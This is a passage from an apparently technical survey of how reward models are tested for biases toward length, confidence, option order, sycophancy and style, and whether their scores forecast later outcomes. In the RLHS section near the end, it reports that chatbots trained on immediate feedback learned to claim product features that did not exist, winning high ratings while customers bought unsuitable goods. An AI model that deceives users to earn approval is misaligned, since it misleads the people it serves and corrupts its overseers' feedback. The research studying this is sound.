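| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 | 27.1 | 0.8 | 31 |

#### Length

The DeBERTa model shows the preference for longer answers already known in 2023. It could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, but it chose the correct answer 84 per cent of the time when that answer was much longer. After the correction its accuracy fell back to near chance, so the apparent accuracy had come from length. The four newer models show the opposite effect, and padding the correct answer made them more likely to choose an incorrect one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference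 for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far.

Some of the penalty may be deserved, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that lengthened the answers from about 170 words to almost 480 may have introduced mistakes. Each answer was rewritten only once, so the test has the weakness that RATE was designed to remove. The correction recovered most of the loss for three of the newer models but made no significant difference for the Skywork Llama model.

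#### Confidence

To test for a preference for confidence, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of an answer. Because the phrase was fixed, they didn't need a rewriter and had no side effects to cancel. Hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and the correction removed almost all of this drop. Before the correction, the models also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. On arithmetic questions, the Skywork Llama model gave the higher score to the hedged version of a wrong answer less than 1 per cent of the time.

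A related test added a label of "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers. Ideally a reward model would favour "high" on questions where it can pick out the right answer and "low" where it cannot. Before correction, the correlation between the label a model favoured and its accuracy was at most 0.35. The full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Skywork Qwen 8B model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Skywork Llama model. For the Llama model, the preference for confident labels must have carried some information about which answers were right.

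#### Order of the options

All five models were more accurate when the correct option appeared in certain positions. In multiple-choice questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions A to D ranged from about 1 point to 28 points, depending on the model and the subject. When the options appeared in a sentence, the DeBERTa model did better if the correct one came last, and the other four did better if it came first. The correction reduced the DeBERTa model's standard deviation on arithmetic from 27.7 points to 4.3 but left the Skywork Llama model's at about 7.6.

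#### Agreement with the user

To test for sycophancy, the researchers took questions that a reward model answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then scored the user's answer above the correct one in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Agreement with the user is less clearly a surface feature than length, because a wrong answer differs from a right one in content. The test isolates the effect of the user's opinion on a ranking that the model otherwise gets right.

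The correction failed here because agreement is sometimes the right response. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, it reduced the rate at which the Skywork Qwen 8B model agreed with a user who was wrong from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent. But on questions that the model got wrong by itself, it also reduced agreement with a user who was right, from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. For the AllenAI model on arithmetic, the correction raised the rate of agreement with wrong answers from 76 to 89 per cent.

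#### The style of particular language models

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models give higher scores to the writing style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 responses, they measured how much more probable the text was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the score. Across ten language models, the correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative. The researchers class this as an effect that cannot be removed using a single direction, because style is mixed up with content. The evidence is weaker than for the other four effects because it is a correlation, and responses typical of a good language model may score higher because they are better.

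#### What the corrections cost

Correcting for length, order and hedging together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The team accepts any loss under 5 points, a generous margin. In best-of-64 selection on arithmetic problems, the length correction reduced the correlation between length and score within each prompt from 0.08 to 0.01 and raised accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. For chat prompts, the team computed a new direction from chat responses instead of reusing the one from arithmetic, so a correction fitted to one kind of text may not be best for another.

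### RM-Bench: correct answers in a plainer style

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* to test whether style can outweigh correctness in a reward model's scores. They collected prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a correct or appropriate response and a faulty one. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled several GPT-4o answers and used known solutions or tests to find a right one and a wrong one. They produced each response in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type.

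Pairing every version of the good response with every version of the faulty one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three settings:

- In the easy setting, the good response has the more elaborate style, so a preference for style helps.
- In the normal setting, both responses have the same style.
- In the hard setting, the faulty response has the more elaborate style, so a preference for style misleads.

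A score that depended only on content would be about equally accurate in all three settings. One that depended only on style would be 100 per cent accurate in the easy setting, about 50 per cent in the normal one and zero in the hard one. The gap between easy and hard accuracy therefore shows how much style affects the score, and normal accuracy shows how well the score tracks content when style is equal.

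The table combines scores from 2024 with recent ones. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested two of the models in the table. Wang and colleagues trained the Gemma model on a public set of Skywork preference pairs.

| Reward model | Reported by | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Liu, Yao and colleagues | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
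| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | Liu, Yao and colleagues | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Wang and colleagues | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | Shinoda and colleagues | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Shinoda and colleagues | 92.8 | 79.7 | 52.4 |

Four of the five models, including the one with 70 billion parameters, lose about 40 points or more between the easy and hard settings. SOLAR, a chat model whose own probabilities served as the score, does better in the hard setting, where the good response is plainer. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports hard scores of 45 to 60 per cent for five further models, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B the highest. Scores from different studies are not always comparable. For example, RM-Mistral-7B scored 44.6 per cent in the hard setting in *BiasReducer* and 34.9 per cent in the original study.

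The hard setting is arguably unfair in the chat section, where the short answers average 40 tokens and the formatted ones more than 400. A reader might reasonably prefer a detailed answer with one error to a correct sentence or two. This concern applies less to mathematics and code, where a response is either right or wrong, but the 2024 Skywork model had its lowest hard scores there, at 28 per cent in mathematics and 31 per cent in code. Errors are also harder to detect in these subjects, so style can have more influence on the ranking.

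These results complicate the finding that newer reward models penalize length. Liu, Miao and colleagues also collected pairs from Arena, a website where people vote between chatbot responses, in which voters rejected the response that the style cues favored. The 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model agreed with the voters on 23 per cent of these pairs. It belongs to the same family as the two Qwen models that penalized padding in arithmetic. The penalty may apply to repetitive working in a short calculation but not to long, formatted answers in general.

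The Arena figure warrants caution because choosing pairs in which the vote went against style also selects votes by careless people and people with unusual tastes. Even a score that matched the average voter perfectly would do badly on those votes.

### Searching without a list of suspects

All these tests begin with a feature that someone already suspected. Two methods from 2026 use language models to propose the features.

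In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain a reward model's choices. The explainer reads two responses, is told which one scored higher, and suggests behaviours that might account for the difference. Another language model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher one should fall. He, Wu and colleagues trained the explainer further on the suggestions that passed both checks.

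Requiring both changes gives some protection against the rewriter's side effects. If the rewriter always tidies the text, the tidying could raise the score when a behaviour is added, but it would also work against the expected fall when the behaviour is removed. After training, 38 to 48 per cent of the explanations passed both checks, depending on the reward model and the explainer. For GPT-4o without this training, the figure was 35 to 38 per cent. More than half the explanations still fail, so each one is a hypothesis that needs its own test.

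From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, the method produced six suspects:

- padding that repeats the same content
- formal or technical wording
- restating details that the user had supplied
- mentioning related uses that the user did not ask about
- more assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence"

The suspected preference for hedging is more surprising than those for padding and assertive wording, because Fein and colleagues' models penalized hedging heavily. The two findings involve different reward models and different phrases. A numerical range can sound expert where "I'm not entirely sure" sounds weak, so a test of one phrase may not show how a model scores expressions of doubt in general. The explainer's output also indicated that RM-Mistral-7B gives higher scores to direct answers without unnecessary commentary, which seems to contradict the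 preference for padding. The two preferences may hold for different prompts.

He and colleagues tested the six suspected features by adding them to rejected responses and training the reward model on the new pairs. Accuracy on RewardHackBench, a benchmark of responses that exploit flaws in reward models, rose from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 per cent, so most of the gain did not depend on targeting those features. The targeted data made more difference on a second benchmark, which tests for biases, where accuracy was 74.5 per cent, compared with 70.1 per cent for the ordinary data.

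*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) starts from the training data. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps a pattern if it predicts the label in each half of the data. A language model then edits the pattern out of the text while preserving the meaning, and the method checks whether the trained model's prediction changes.

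Ravuru and Srivastava built the method for text classifiers, and their results there show that the last step matters because a feature can strongly predict a label in the data without affecting the model. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, they found ten predictive patterns. The classifier BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. One pattern multiplied the odds of a label by ten, but neither classifier used it.

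For reward models, they have run only the first part of the method, on the preference pairs in RewardBench 2. In the safety subset, the odds that a response was the preferred one were 161 times as high if it contained an apologetic refusal. In the subset on staying focused, the rejected responses tended to be longer and more heavily formatted. Markdown headers helped predict which response was preferred in the factuality subset, as did a teacherly opening phrase in the mathematics subset. Only the subset on precise instructions, where the six models in the previous section were least accurate, had no significant pattern among 95 candidates.

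This search did not involve any reward models, so it does not show that any of them use these clues. But a model could do well on the focus subset partly by giving lower scores to long, heavily formatted responses, which affects how to interpret its benchmark score.

### When length or tone is part of quality

Raters can have good reasons to prefer a longer answer. Someone who asks how vaccines work probably wants more than one sentence, and a beginner may need steps that an expert would skip. Headings help in a manual but get in the way in a short message. Hedging is useful when the answer is uncertain. In these cases, length, headings and hedging affect how well the response serves the person who asked, so a score that ignored them would be a worse measure of quality.

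A reasonable test should therefore allow some sensitivity to length and tone. Fein and colleagues ask only that extra words not make a wrong answer beat a right one. For tone, they rank answers from best to worst: correct and direct, correct and hedged, wrong and hedged, wrong and direct. By this standard, their own correction sometimes goes too far. On arithmetic questions that the Skywork Llama model ranked correctly, it scored the direct version of the right answer higher than the hedged one 100 per cent of the time before the correction and only 60 per cent afterwards.

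Controlling for length can also remove information about quality. One method, locally weighted regression, estimates the typical score at each length and subtracts it. If better answers tend to be longer, some of what it subtracts is the reward for being better. Shinoda and colleagues compared it on RM-Bench with a simpler method that takes 0.001 points off for every character:

| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Overall (%) |
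|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Typical score at each length subtracted | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |

Subtracting the typical score reversed the model's style preference rather than removing it, so plainer responses now had the advantage. Overall accuracy stayed the same because gains in RM-Bench's hard setting offset losses in its easy setting, and the benchmark weights the two equally. Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they reweighted the training pairs, gaining 14.2 points in the hard setting and losing 14.0 in the easy one.

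The two settings are not equally common in real preference data. Suppose that the more elaborate response is better in 60 per cent of pairs, which is within the range Singhal and colleagues reported for longer responses, and that the accuracies in the table also hold for real data. The uncorrected model would be right on 0.6 × 88.4 + 0.4 × 49.8 = 73.0 per cent of pairs. Subtracting the typical score would lower this to 67.8 per cent, while the fixed penalty would raise it slightly, to 73.3 per cent.

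## Testing whether the score predicts what comes next

The tests so far measure which properties of a finished response affect its score. The score might also depend on what is likely to happen next. This "future value" could mean how a half-written response will end, how the conversation will go after the current turn, or how the user will fare once the conversation is over. Someone who asks a chatbot which laptop to buy may get a fluent answer, have a pleasant conversation and still end up with the wrong laptop. A score can predict one of these outcomes well and another badly, so each needs its own test.

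A forecast also depends on who writes the rest. A half-finished proof is more likely to end up correct if a strong mathematician completes it than if a beginner does. The claim that a score is a value function is therefore incomplete unless we say which policy will write the rest.

### Half-written responses

A reward model can score a response at any point. The network processes text from left to right, so its activation at the fortieth token of the response depends only on the prompt and the first forty tokens. The reward head can convert that activation into a score, as it does at the end of the response. Some text-generation systems use these scores to abandon weak drafts early or to choose the next words.

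#### What the loss leaves open

The Bradley-Terry loss compares only the scores of whole responses. In *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward model trained with this loss may therefore give a partial response any score. Their example is a model that returns 0 after every token until the last, when it returns the correct score. This model fits the data as well as any other, but a system that used it to choose words would get no guidance until the final token.

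The theorem concerns what the loss permits, but a real network might still produce informative scores partway through a response. It computes all its scores with the same weights, so training on the final ones could also improve the earlier ones. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested this with reward models trained from seven base models on a public set of Skywork preference pairs. On held-out pairs, he compared the two responses' scores at the midpoint and at the end. With standard training, the better response had the higher midpoint score in 48 to 60 per cent of pairs and the higher final score in 84 to 94 per cent. Guessing would be right in 50 per cent.

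The table gives results for five of the base models. The last two columns are for models trained with two extra loss terms.

| Base model | Standard, whole response (%) | Standard, first half (%) | Extra terms, whole response (%) | Extra terms, first half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 48.0 | 84.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 52.0 | 90.4 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 51.1 | 92.5 | 84.7 |
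| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 | 60.1 | 93.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 60.1 | 93.6 | 88.9 |

The first halves clearly contain a good deal of information about which response is better, because the modified models extract it from the same training data. After standard training, the midpoint score reflects little of that information. The paper's title is therefore true of models trained with the extra terms, but these results are evidence against it for ordinary reward models.

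This failure does no harm in the usual form of reinforcement learning, which uses one score for the whole response. He, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* that such a score gives an unbiased estimate of how to adjust the probability of every token, provided that it equals the sum of the tokens' true contributions. Meaningless midpoint scores matter when a system acts on them or a researcher treats them as judgments of the response so far.

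#### Why partial and final scores still correlate

Several studies of text-generation methods report results that seem to conflict with Nikulkov's. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) found a positive correlation between partial and final scores among responses to the same prompt, using 100 prompts and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found a correlation of 0.81 between the reward model ArmoRM's scores for the first 100 tokens and for the whole response. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), which used a DeBERTa reward model and 50 prompts, the correlation rose steadily as the model scored more of the response.

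Part of the 0.81 doesn't come from forecasting. Responses shorter than 100 tokens have identical partial and final scores because the partial score already covers the whole response. The figure also pools responses to different prompts, so if the model scores every response to one prompt highly, their partial and final scores will both be high. The comparison within prompts avoids this second problem.

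A more general difficulty is that the partial text is part of the final text. A score that measured only the text so far, without forecasting the rest, would still correlate with the final score, and more strongly as the text grew. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) found that the correlation does rise with length, and that longer partial responses score higher on average. A true forecast of the final score should not rise on average as a given set of responses unfolds, because good and bad surprises should cancel out. This evidence is only suggestive, since long partial responses can come only from long responses, which may have higher final scores.

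How a system presents the text may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Nikulkov reads the score at a token in the middle of a response. If a system instead cuts the response off and adds the usual end marker, it gets the score of a complete but very short answer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results showed how much that marker can affect the score.

Reward models trained on labels for single steps differ because their training includes unfinished solutions. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that these models' rankings of mathematical solutions become stable after about a third of the text.

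#### Two terms that turn the score into a forecast

Nikulkov's aim was for the score after token k, written r(k), to equal the average final score of responses that begin with those k tokens. He added two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss for each response, where K is the last token:

- Lookahead: the sum of (r(k) − r(K))² over all earlier tokens k
- Smoothness: the sum of (r(k−1) − r(k))² over all neighbouring tokens

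In both, training treats the later score as a fixed target and adjusts only the earlier one.

A squared penalty favors the average final score because the model must give one number to an opening that can lead to several final scores. Suppose that responses with a certain opening finish with a score of 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the model gives the opening a score of v, the average penalty is 0.25(4 − v)² + 0.75v², which is lowest at v = 1, the average final score.

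Reinforcement learning researchers use the same two penalties to train value functions. The Monte Carlo method moves the estimate at each point towards the total reward that followed. Here the only reward comes at the end, so that total is the final score, which is also the target in the lookahead term. Temporal-difference learning moves each estimate towards the next one, as the smoothness term does, so information about the ending reaches earlier points one step at a time. A value function normally learns from a reward supplied from outside, while Nikulkov's targets are the model's own final scores. If those scores are higher for longer answers, the forecasts will be too.

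The lookahead and smoothness terms each work alone. On the Llama model, lookahead with a weight of 0.01 raised accuracy on first halves from 53.4 to 77.9 per cent and left accuracy on whole responses at 92.7. Smoothness with a weight of 3 raised first-half accuracy to 82.1 per cent but lowered whole-response accuracy by about one point. Larger weights reduce accuracy on whole responses, which fell to 72.8 per cent with a lookahead weight of 1. Nikulkov writes that final accuracy falls faster if training can also adjust the target, but his tables show the reverse for lookahead at six of the seven weights he tried.

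The scores are only approximately averages. Early scores were too low for responses that ended up preferred and too high for those that ended up rejected, but a perfect forecaster would show the same pattern, because sorting responses by their labels uses information about how they ended. The correlation between the remaining error and the score is stronger evidence, since high forecasts tended to be too low and low forecasts too high. The scores also often jumped at the end marker, which is reasonable because until then the response could still go wrong or correct a mistake.

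In one of Nikulkov's examples, a response listing Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8. The score dropped sharply at that token, then partly recovered as later numbers were correct. The standard model's scores for the same list fluctuated with no clear pattern. In another example, a response to "What is the capital of Italy?" began with "It is", and the score fell slightly before rising at "Rome".

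#### Whose continuation the forecast assumes

Nikulkov's method averages over the responses in the training data, so it forecasts how a response will turn out if whoever wrote those responses continues it. A policy in training may write differently. Nikulkov's results suggest that the forecasts transfer to other datasets about as well as the final scores do. A Llama model trained on the Skywork pairs with the extra terms ranked first halves correctly in 84.6 per cent of held-out Skywork pairs, 71.1 per cent of pairs from UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, and 58.0 per cent of pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Its accuracy on whole responses fell similarly, from 92.1 to 75.4 and 62.6 per cent. He also used a frozen copy of the model as the value function in PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and the policy did about as well as it did with the separately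 trained value function that PPO normally uses.

None of these results fully separates a forecast from a judgement of the text so far. Good openings usually belong to good responses, so a model could reach 89 per cent on first halves just by judging them well. The direct test, in which a named policy completes each opening many times, would be most informative on openings that look bad but usually lead to good responses, such as a mathematical solution with a slip that the policy nearly always corrects two lines later. The slip should lower the score if the model is judging the text so far, but not if it is forecasting the quality of the finished response.

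Results in mathematics hint that predicting whether a solution will end correctly differs from judging whether its steps are correct. The ProcessBench benchmark tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. A version of Nikulkov's model trained on mathematics, with labels only for final answers, scored 44.9 out of 100. A model of similar size trained on labels for individual steps scored 73.5. Richer labels probably account for much of this gap, but a model that predicts the final result should also penalize an error less if solutions with that error often still reach the right answer.

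Rashid and colleagues propose a simpler change to training. They cut both responses in a pair to the same length and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to these openings, keeping the label given to the full responses. With unlimited data, the logistic function of the difference between the openings' scores equals the probability that a full response starting with the first opening beats one starting with the second. This is also a forecast, but of which response will win rather than of the final score.

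#### Policies trained directly on preferences

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs, usually by direct preference optimization, or DPO. The score of a response is β × log(π / π₀), where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained policy and the starting policy give the response. DPO fits these scores with the Bradley-Terry loss. Rafailov and colleagues argue in *From r to Q* (2024) that a policy trained this way also encodes a value for every token.

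Their argument treats each token as an action. Let V be the value of the text so far if the best policy completes it, counting both the final reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If reward arrives only at the end, the best policy satisfies, for every token before the last,

β × log(π(token) / π₀(token)) = V(after the token) − V(before the token)

For the last token, the final reward replaces V(after the token). *2D-DPO* (2024) adds up these terms over a response. Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is the reward minus the value of the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so its value drops out of the loss. The sum over the first half of a response is the change in value since the prompt.

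Rashid and colleagues' theorem does not apply here because a policy's probabilities must sum to one at every token, so the probabilities of all whole responses determine the probability of every opening. The resulting value, V, gives better endings more weight than a plain average would, because the trained policy will produce them more often. Suppose that β is 1 and the starting policy would finish an opening with a reward of 0 half the time and 2 the other half. The plain average is 1, but V is the logarithm of the average of e⁰ and e², about 1.43.

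This result concerns the best policy for some reward, but real training sees only a few of the possible responses. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that a response's reward is the sum of contributions from its tokens. That assumption is doubtful when, for example, a late sentence contradicts an earlier one. Nikulkov's experiments partly support the claim. Models he trained with a DPO-style objective, without the extra terms, picked the better response 74 to 80 per cent of the time when given only the first halves, but they were 6 to 11 percentage points less accurate than standard reward models on whole responses.

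### The rest of the conversation

In a chat, a whole response is one action, and the conversation usually continues after it. A rater comparing two responses might consider only how good each one is now, or might also consider how the conversation would go after each one. These two ways of judging produce different labels, and a reward model trained on the labels will reproduce whichever one the raters used.

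#### Reward and regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare these habits in tasks where a person watches two short stretches of behaviour and picks one. The usual assumption is that people prefer the stretch with the higher return, meaning the larger sum of rewards within it. The alternative is that they prefer the one with less regret. Let V*(s) be the total reward still available from situation s to someone who always acts in the best way. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a stretch is

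V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end))

Regret measures how much worse off the person is than if they had acted perfectly. For a single step, it is the negative of the optimal advantage. Adding up the steps gives the formula, because the value at the end of each step cancels the value at the start of the next.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference between return and regret with two paths across a grid on which every step gives a reward of −1 until the traveller reaches a goal. Both paths start five steps from the goal, so V*(start) is −5. Each is two steps long, so each has a return of −2, but one heads towards the goal and the other away from it. The path towards the goal ends three steps from it, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The path away from the goal ends seven steps from it, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4.

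A model based on return predicts that people will be indifferent between the two paths, though most would surely choose the good one. The regret model replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula with the negative of the regret, so the probability of choosing the good path is 1 / (1 + e^−4), or about 98 per cent.

When chance affects the outcome, regret in its full definition depends on the decision and not on luck. Buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket wins, so buying a winning ticket still has positive regret.

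To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, then asked them to compare pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the return model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the person's actual choice was typically given a probability of 57, 54 and 50 per cent respectively. The regret model fits better, but both models leave most of the variation unexplained. Pairs with the same difference in return provide more persuasive evidence. Among these, people still tended to choose the route that improved the van's position more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

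Instruction can also change how raters judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a follow-up, presents training and interfaces meant to lead people to judge by return or by regret, whichever the designer chooses. Whether labels reflect the future may therefore depend on how a project instructs its raters.

#### What the reward model would then have learned

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, ask what happens if people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by return. Under either account, the probability of a choice is the logistic function of the difference between two sums, one for each stretch of behaviour. Training fits the function whose sums best explain the choices. That function is the reward if people judged by return and the optimal advantage if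 they judged by regret. The data format, loss and code are the same in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from the training run which one the network has learned.

For a single response that ends the interaction, the distinction between reward and optimal advantage disappears. When comparing two such responses to the same prompt, V*(start) is the same for both, and V*(end) is zero because nothing follows. The difference in regret is therefore the difference in reward with the sign reversed. The optimal advantage equals the reward minus a number that depends only on the prompt, and the loss doesn't determine that number.

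The difference reappears when the conversation continues. In the invented example below, a user has asked a vague question, and the chatbot can either give a general answer or ask what the user needs.

| Response | Reward this turn | Best total available afterwards | Sum | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General answer | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Clarifying question | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Raters who judge by the current turn would choose the general answer 88 per cent of the time, while those who judge by regret would choose the clarifying question just as often. A reward model trained on the regret-based labels would score the question higher, so a policy that picked the highest-scoring response at each turn would serve the user's longer-term interest.

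Knox and colleagues think this explains why the standard way of training chatbots works better than expected. Developers train them to maximize the score of each response by itself, as if the conversation ended there. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already accounts for the rest of the conversation, so maximizing it turn by turn is correct.

The explanation requires raters to know what each response would lead to. When a response is a clarifying question, raters labelling ordinary preference data have to imagine the user's reply and the answer that follows. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) simulates both before anyone assigns a label. Its annotators favour the response whose final answer matches what they had in mind, and ties go to the direct answer to discourage needless questions.

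#### Adding up the scores

A developer who adds up a score over the turns of a conversation is treating it as a reward. If the score is actually an optimal advantage, this is a mistake, but it is harmless when the values are exact. The best action in any situation has an optimal advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so the highest possible total is 0, and only a policy that takes the best action at every turn reaches it.

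A trained network's scores are not exact, and because the constant is undetermined, the best action need not score 0. If every score is 1 too high, a perfect five-turn conversation totals 5 and a perfect twenty-turn conversation totals 20, so a policy that maximizes the total will prolong conversations. If every score is 1 too low, it will end them early. In a chat, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so each turn adds a different arbitrary amount to the total.

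Knox and colleagues looked for this bias in 90 small gridworlds, tasks in which an agent moves between squares. They generated preferences from the regret formula, trained a function on them, and compared two agents that used it. One took the highest-scoring action at each step, while the other treated the scores as rewards and maximized their sum. They used the highest total score available on any loop, a route that returns to its starting square, to predict which agent would do better. If that total is positive, the second agent will circle forever instead of finishing, and if it is negative, that agent will finish even when it should not.

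The two agents performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the difference was in the direction the researchers had predicted. In the other two, both agents came close to the best possible result. The bias is therefore predictable but was not common in these tasks. Training on stretches that continue past the end of the task, where further steps earn nothing, moved the best score in each situation closer to 0, but not all the way.

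All this evidence comes from gridworlds, and in the 1,080 runs even the preferences were artificial. The case for language models is by analogy, that training with the same loss on the same kind of labels would produce the same kind of function. It depends on chat raters judging by regret, which the van experiment can't establish. People who have played a simple game know a good route from each square, but chat raters seldom know the best way to continue a conversation, and many label only one turn.

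To test the idea on a chat reward model, researchers would need pairs of responses in which the one that seems better now leads to a worse conversation. A policy would continue both conversations many times, and raters would judge the results. If the reward model's scores agreed with those later judgements rather than with ratings of the single turn, that would directly support the regret interpretation.

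### What happens to the user afterwards

A rater who judges whether advice is helpful is predicting its effects outside the conversation, and the advice can distort that prediction. If a chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, a customer who wants 8K will expect to be pleased with it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by comparing feedback given before and after the outcome was known.

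#### Training with and without hindsight

In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. Each customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and some also want the lowest price. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, acted as the customers. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy, and picked the shop with the more satisfactory service.

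Liang and colleagues collected these preferences in two ways. With immediate feedback, the simulated customer chose between the shops straight after the conversation. With hindsight feedback, it first learned whether the product it had bought met its requirement. Each method produced 10,000 training pairs, which the team used to train chatbots with reinforcement learning and with DPO.

They measured how well the customer actually did on a scale from −1 to 1. Buying nothing counts as 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature counts as −1. Otherwise, the value is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if televisions at $1,438 and $1,860 both have 8K resolution, a customer who needs 8K and buys the more expensive one gets 0.77.

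The table gives the results for a chatbot built on Llama-2-7B. The satisfaction ratings are also on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Customer's real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | With hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | With hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

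After the chatbot was trained by reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, its customers were almost perfectly satisfied. Their average outcome was −0.71, so at least 71 per cent of them must have bought something that lacked the feature they required. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products did not have.

The DPO rows show that errors in a reward model can't be the whole explanation, because DPO doesn't use a separate reward model. The labels themselves rewarded false claims, so a reward model that predicted the labels perfectly would have rewarded them too.

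#### Why a rough simulation is enough

Simulated hindsight can help even when the simulated future is inaccurate. With immediate feedback, the chatbot can raise its rating by making the customer expect a good outcome. Exaggeration can't improve a simulated outcome, because the model of the world that produces it does not use the chatbot's claims. Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the small chatbot's own base model. After reinforcement learning, the real outcome was 0.12, slightly below the 0.18 achieved with the larger simulator and far above −0.71.

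#### Two hundred people

The team then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, both built on Llama-3-8B with DPO. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Customer's real outcome | Regret rate |
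|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Feedback with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The regret rate here is simpler than regret in Knox and colleagues' sense: it comes from buyers' choices to keep or return the product.

Before the outcome, the two chatbots' average ratings differed by 0.05 points, which is well within chance for groups of 100. A reward model that predicted these first ratings perfectly would have given the two chatbots nearly the same average score, even though one left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing and the other helped them. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, customers' first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had done. For the other chatbot they did, presumably because its customers had accurate information when they rated it.

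This is good evidence that immediate ratings can fail to predict how users will fare. It is less direct evidence about reward models, because Liang and colleagues measured how trained chatbots behaved, not how accurate any reward model's scores were. A direct test would be to score recorded conversations with a reward model and correlate the scores with the customers' later outcomes.

The shopping task is also close to a worst case, since the customer can't check any claim before buying. Where raters can look things up or run the code, their immediate judgement should be a better guide. The training labels came from a language model. In a separate check on ten scenarios, its choice of shop matched the majority of 30 people every time, but that would not be surprising even if the true rate of agreement were 80 per cent.

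Feedback given in hindsight can account only for the consequences that the person giving it has seen. Liang and colleagues describe a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $950 model as the only one that met the requirement, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. In hindsight, the customer would see only that the dishwasher they bought had adjustable racks, so the extra $180 would not affect their feedback.

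## Testing whose judgements the score reflects

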